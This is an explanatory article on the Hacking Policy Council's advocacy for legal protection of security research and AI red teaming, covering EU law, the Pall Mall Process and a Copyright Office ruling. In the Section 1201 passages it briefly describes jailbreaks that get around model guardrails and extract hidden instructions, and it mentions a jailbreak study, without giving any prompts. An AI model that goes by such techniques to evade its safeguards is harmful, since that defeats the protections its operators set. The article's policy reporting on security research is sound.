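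The Center's November 2025 article described the council as representing "cybersecurity professionals, researchers, and companies." Researchers do have some ties to it. disclose.io says its members helped launch the council, and the academics were its partners for the Copyright Office filing, though that gives them no evident say in later filings. Geiger told Axios at the launch that the council planned to bring in more organisations. The two that have visibly joined since then are Microsoft and Trend Micro, which had about 7,000 employees at the time.

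## What the council asks for and how it works

The council works mainly by sending written comments to governments. Much of this work is public, but its effect on laws is harder to determine because other groups often asked for the same changes at the same time.

### The four goals

In November 2026 the council's page listed four goals:

- a more favourable legal environment for vulnerability disclosure, bug bounties, AI red teaming, good-faith security research and penetration testing
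- closer collaboration between security specialists, businesses and policymakers
- no new legal restrictions on security research, penetration testing, AI red teaming or vulnerability disclosure
- wider use of vulnerability disclosure policies, and more contact between organisations and researchers

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law (2023) announced nearly the same goals at the launch. The council has since added AI red teaming to the two goals that concern the law. The first no longer includes "independent repair for security," which roughly means fixing a flaw in a product without depending on its maker.

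The council has not explained why it dropped repair, and the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law still includes repair in its description of the council. Repair may just have become less important to the members. In 2024 the US Copyright Office considered AI research and the repair of commercial equipment in the same proceeding. The council filed comments on AI research, but the office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) does not list it among the participants on repair. The repair proposal covered much more than security, so the council's absence is only weak evidence that its members had lost interest in repair.

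### How the council prepares a filing

Most filings start when a government agency asks for comments on something it is planning. The Center's staff and the member companies draft a joint response, which the council sends to the agency. In February 2024, for example, the Hacking Policy Council answered questions from the standards agency NIST about testing AI systems. It advised NIST to treat testing as one part of a security programme, alongside measures such as risk assessment and incident response plans.

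The council can also raise a subject itself. In May 2023, council members signed a letter to the Office of Foreign Assets Control, which administers US sanctions. They asked whether a company may accept a vulnerability report from someone in a comprehensively sanctioned country, and whether it may ask follow-up questions. The letter concerned only unpaid reports. Without clear guidance, a cautious company might ignore such a report and leave its users exposed.

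The council submits other filings jointly with the Cybersecurity Coalition. It also meets officials in person, as Geiger did at the Copyright Office in August 2024.

The council has not made public how its members agree on a text. Individual members signed the sanctions letter, so a company that disagreed could presumably have declined to sign. A filing in the council's name does not show which members agreed with it.

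Members also speak on their own behalf. According to the U.S. Copyright Office, HackerOne's Ilona Cohen and Geiger appeared as separate panelists at one of its hearings in April 2024. That same month, Cohen (2024) asked the Justice Department to protect people who test AI systems much as it protects security researchers. HackerOne and the council wanted similar things, so the separate filings do not indicate a dispute.

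People outside the member companies have had at least one chance to contribute. In November 2025 the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law invited anyone working on vulnerability research or security products to send ideas for an upcoming filing to an address at Venable. It did not say who would decide which ideas to use.

### Forty-one pieces of work

In November 2026, the council's page listed 41 pieces of work, a little under one a month. Eleven were from 2023, 13 from 2024, 11 from 2025 and 6 from 2026.

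The total is rough, because the list mixes filings with events and articles and leaves out some joint filings. *Advocacy and Activism* credits the council with more than 35 comments, statements and resources, which is close to the page's total, but disclose.io may have counted from the same list. The lower figure for 2026 may reflect the change of coordinator, or governments may have held fewer consultations that mattered to the members.

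Seven of the 17 entries for 2025 and 2026 concern the Pall Mall Process, more than any other subject.

### The Pall Mall Process

The UK and France lead the Pall Mall Process, a series of talks on commercial tools and services for breaking into computers, such as spyware. According to the UK government, the process began in London in February 2024 and includes states, businesses and civil society. Between August and October that year, the two governments asked for views on good practice.

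The talks matter to the council because a penetration tester may use much the same tools as a spyware company. Rules that restrict the tools rather than how people use them could stop legitimate work.

The first main result was a code of practice for governments, which had 27 signatories by November 2025. It commits them to use intrusion tools only when necessary, proportionate and legally authorised. The Center wrote that the code also recognises penetration testing, red teaming, coordinated disclosure and bug bounties as lawful and beneficial, and that this wording "directly reflects HPC's push to protect ethical hacking."

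This claim of influence is fairly specific, but it comes from the council's own parent organisation. The council took part from the start, and the wording matches what it wanted. However, other participants could have asked for the same thing, and neither government appears to have credited the council.

The Center complained that the code still let governments buy high-risk spyware, and worried that its references to "researcher controls" might lead to licences for security research. The process then turned to guidelines for industry, which the organisers planned to draft in 2026. Each stage brings a new consultation, which probably helps explain why Pall Mall takes up so much of the council's list.

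### The European Cyber Resilience Act

The council's first big campaign was against the EU's draft Cyber Resilience Act, which set a 24-hour deadline for reporting exploited flaws and failed to distinguish researchers from criminals.

The EU adopted the law in October 2024 and kept the 24-hour deadline. The reporting duty applies from 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited flaw in its product must send:

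- an early warning within 24 hours
- more information within 72 hours, including the general nature of the flaw and of the attack
- a final report no later than 14 days after a fix or other remedy becomes available

The manufacturer reports through a shared platform to a national response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The early warning requires little technical detail, so a stolen copy would be less useful to an attacker than the founders feared. The 72-hour report is more sensitive, and there may well still be no patch by then.

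The council got more of what it wanted on researchers. Under the final law, a flaw counts as actively exploited only if there is reliable evidence that a *malicious* actor has used it without the system owner's permission. According to the law's preamble, companies should not have to report flaws that people find through good-faith testing. The national team that receives a report may delay sharing it with other countries' teams in exceptional circumstances, for example while a researcher and a manufacturer are coordinating disclosure.

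No independent account credits the council with these changes, though they address some of the founders' complaints and their timing is consistent with its influence. The security experts who signed the 2023 open letter were also pressing the EU to reconsider. The campaign failed to win the founders' main demand, that governments should not be told about exploited flaws before a fix exists.

The council has since turned to how the EU applies the law. Its later filings include some on guidance and on delayed notification. Delayed notification could matter a lot in practice, since the power to hold back a report has little effect if national teams rarely use it.

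### AI red teaming and the copyright exemption

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI that treated red teaming as an important safety measure. The order used the term for almost any structured search for flaws in an AI system, including harmful or discriminatory output, whereas security specialists normally use it for imitating an attacker.

The council published recommendations on AI red teaming in December 2023. Geiger and Tanvi Chopra argued in the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *AI Hacking in the White House’s Executive Order* that agencies should say whether legal protections for security research also covered tests for harmful output, and extend those protections if they did not. They also criticised the executive order for leaving out independent researchers.

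Section 1201, the copyright rule against breaking digital locks, has an exemption for security research. The Copyright Office reviews the exemptions every three years. A petitioner named Weiss asked for a new exemption for research into bias in generative AI. The council supported the petition but wanted a broader exemption for AI "trustworthiness" research, including research on copyright infringement and other harmful outputs.

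The Justice Department's computer crime section supported the proposal, writing that good-faith research on harmful AI outputs should have the same kind of exemption as security research. Senator Mark Warner also backed wider protection but wanted clear signs of good faith. The Hacking Policy Council answered that its proposed safeguards provided them.

Trade groups for software makers and copyright owners opposed the exemption. They argued that it was too broad and that its supporters had not identified the locks they needed to break. They also thought that lawmakers, rather than the Copyright Office, should settle such questions.

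In October 2024 the Register of Copyrights, who heads the U.S. Copyright Office, recommended refusing the exemption. The Librarian of Congress, who makes the final decision, accepted all her recommendations, according to the office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024).

The Register did not think the research was harmful. She called it valuable and probably noninfringing. Her objection was that Section 1201 was not what stood in its way. The evidence mostly concerned online services such as ChatGPT, where the company can close a researcher's account whatever copyright law allows. She then considered the barriers that the council and its allies had described:

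- **Accounts.** A banned researcher might open a new account. Most district courts have held that using valid login details does not count as breaking a lock, even if the user lacks permission. Hacking the login system itself could be illegal under Section 1201.
- **Rate limits.** Services restrict how many requests a user can send in a given time. A researcher who waits between requests is complying with the limit. Sending requests from changing internet addresses probably does not break a lock either.
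- **Guardrails.** These are filters and training that discourage a model from producing harmful output. People can often get around them with a cleverly worded prompt, known as a jailbreak. The Register found that guardrails do not control access to a copyrighted work, and that the system seems to process a jailbreak like any other prompt.

The evidence that fear of Section 1201 had stopped research was also weak. The council had cited *Masterkey*, in which Deng and colleagues tested jailbreaks on several chatbots. They ran only a small experiment on Baidu's Ernie because of its rate limits and the risk of suspension, but they did not say that copyright law had deterred them. Reid Southen, the banned researcher in the council's memorandum, finished his project on new accounts. There was no evidence that Midjourney, the image-generator company, had threatened him under Section 1201.

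The council's requirement of authorisation for research on someone else's machine was also a problem because, as the U.S. Copyright Office pointed out, a researcher who has the company's permission does not need an exemption. Keeping the condition would have left out the researchers with the strongest complaint. Dropping it would also have been difficult, because the Register said she would have "significant reservations" about letting people bypass controls on servers they had no right to use.

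The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the Copyright Office on exemptions, disagreed with the outcome. It agreed that Section 1201 did not cover opening new accounts or avoiding rate limits, but thought it would cover using a jailbreak to extract a model's hidden instructions. It also gave more weight to researchers' statements that they feared legal action.

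The council did not get the exemption, but it did get a useful clarification. In their August 2024 memorandum, the council and its academic partners had asked the office to state explicitly if these barriers fell outside Section 1201. The Register largely did so, and researchers can cite her view if a company threatens a claim. Her view does not bind courts, and she said she was not approving of the conduct.

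The council's involvement here is well documented because the Register repeatedly cites and answers its comments. The council shares credit for the clarification with the academics, who made many of the same arguments, and with NTIA, which also asked the office to comment on these questions.

The Register of Copyrights refused to reinterpret the existing security exemption to cover bias and other harmful output. She suggested that Congress might want to act and invited supporters to bring better evidence to the next three-yearly round.

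### HackerOne's safe harbor

In January 2026, HackerOne introduced a voluntary framework for AI research. A company that adopts it authorises good-faith testing of its AI systems. The framework does not depend on Congress or the Copyright Office. HackerOne describes it as building on a similar statement it introduced for ordinary software in 2022.

The council asks for legal changes that would protect researchers whichever company's systems they test. HackerOne's framework cannot bind prosecutors or companies that have not adopted it. But it may help with a problem that the copyright exemption would not have addressed, because the company that controls the accounts can agree not to treat good-faith testing as a breach of its rules.

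AI companies also set their own terms for outside research. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI commissions red teaming from researchers it selects, some of whom may work only five to ten hours a year. OpenAI has a separate programme for research on safety and misuse. Anthropic's disclosure policy covers testing done solely to find a reportable vulnerability, and the company expects researchers to do no more than they need to prove that the vulnerability exists. The policy might therefore not cover a study of bias.

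New laws have done little to fill the gap. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) examined ten state bills on advanced AI and found no safe harbor for security research that uses AI. The bills place duties on developers rather than researchers, but a cautious developer could respond by restricting what researchers may do with its models. Michigan's bill, for instance, would require large developers to plan for a cyberattack "conducted by or assisted by a foundation model," and a researcher's harmless scan could look much like the start of such an attack.

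### AI filings in 2025 and 2026

President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and his administration then asked for ideas for an AI Action Plan. The council sent comments in March. No one appears to have credited the council with a particular part of the finished plan.

In October 2026 the council commented on the National Vulnerability Database, NIST's public catalogue of known flaws. In August, according to *Policy Pulse*, NIST had opened a 60-day consultation on rebuilding the database, and the council was probably responding to that. Defenders use the database to decide which flaws to fix first, so it matters more as AI models find flaws faster. It is too early to expect a result from the council's comments.

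In its late 2026 text *Securing Super Intelligence Requires Protecting Good-Faith Security Research*, the council asks a "Task Force" to protect legitimate security research in its recommendations and to deal directly with the council and the research community.

This is almost certainly the White House task force that Trump announced in early October (ABC News, *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force*, 2026), since the name and timing both match. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force had formally adopted its charter by mid-October. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that it had told AI companies to report incidents.

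The council competes with others for the task force's attention. In a letter published on 17 November, the Senate Commerce Committee (2026) urged the task force to bring together AI developers, security companies, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies. The committee mentions independent security experts only later, saying they should help NIST write guidance on defensive AI tools. Several council members could attend as AI developers or security companies, but a researcher who works alone would find it much harder to get in. If the 120 days began in mid-October, they will end around mid-February 2027.
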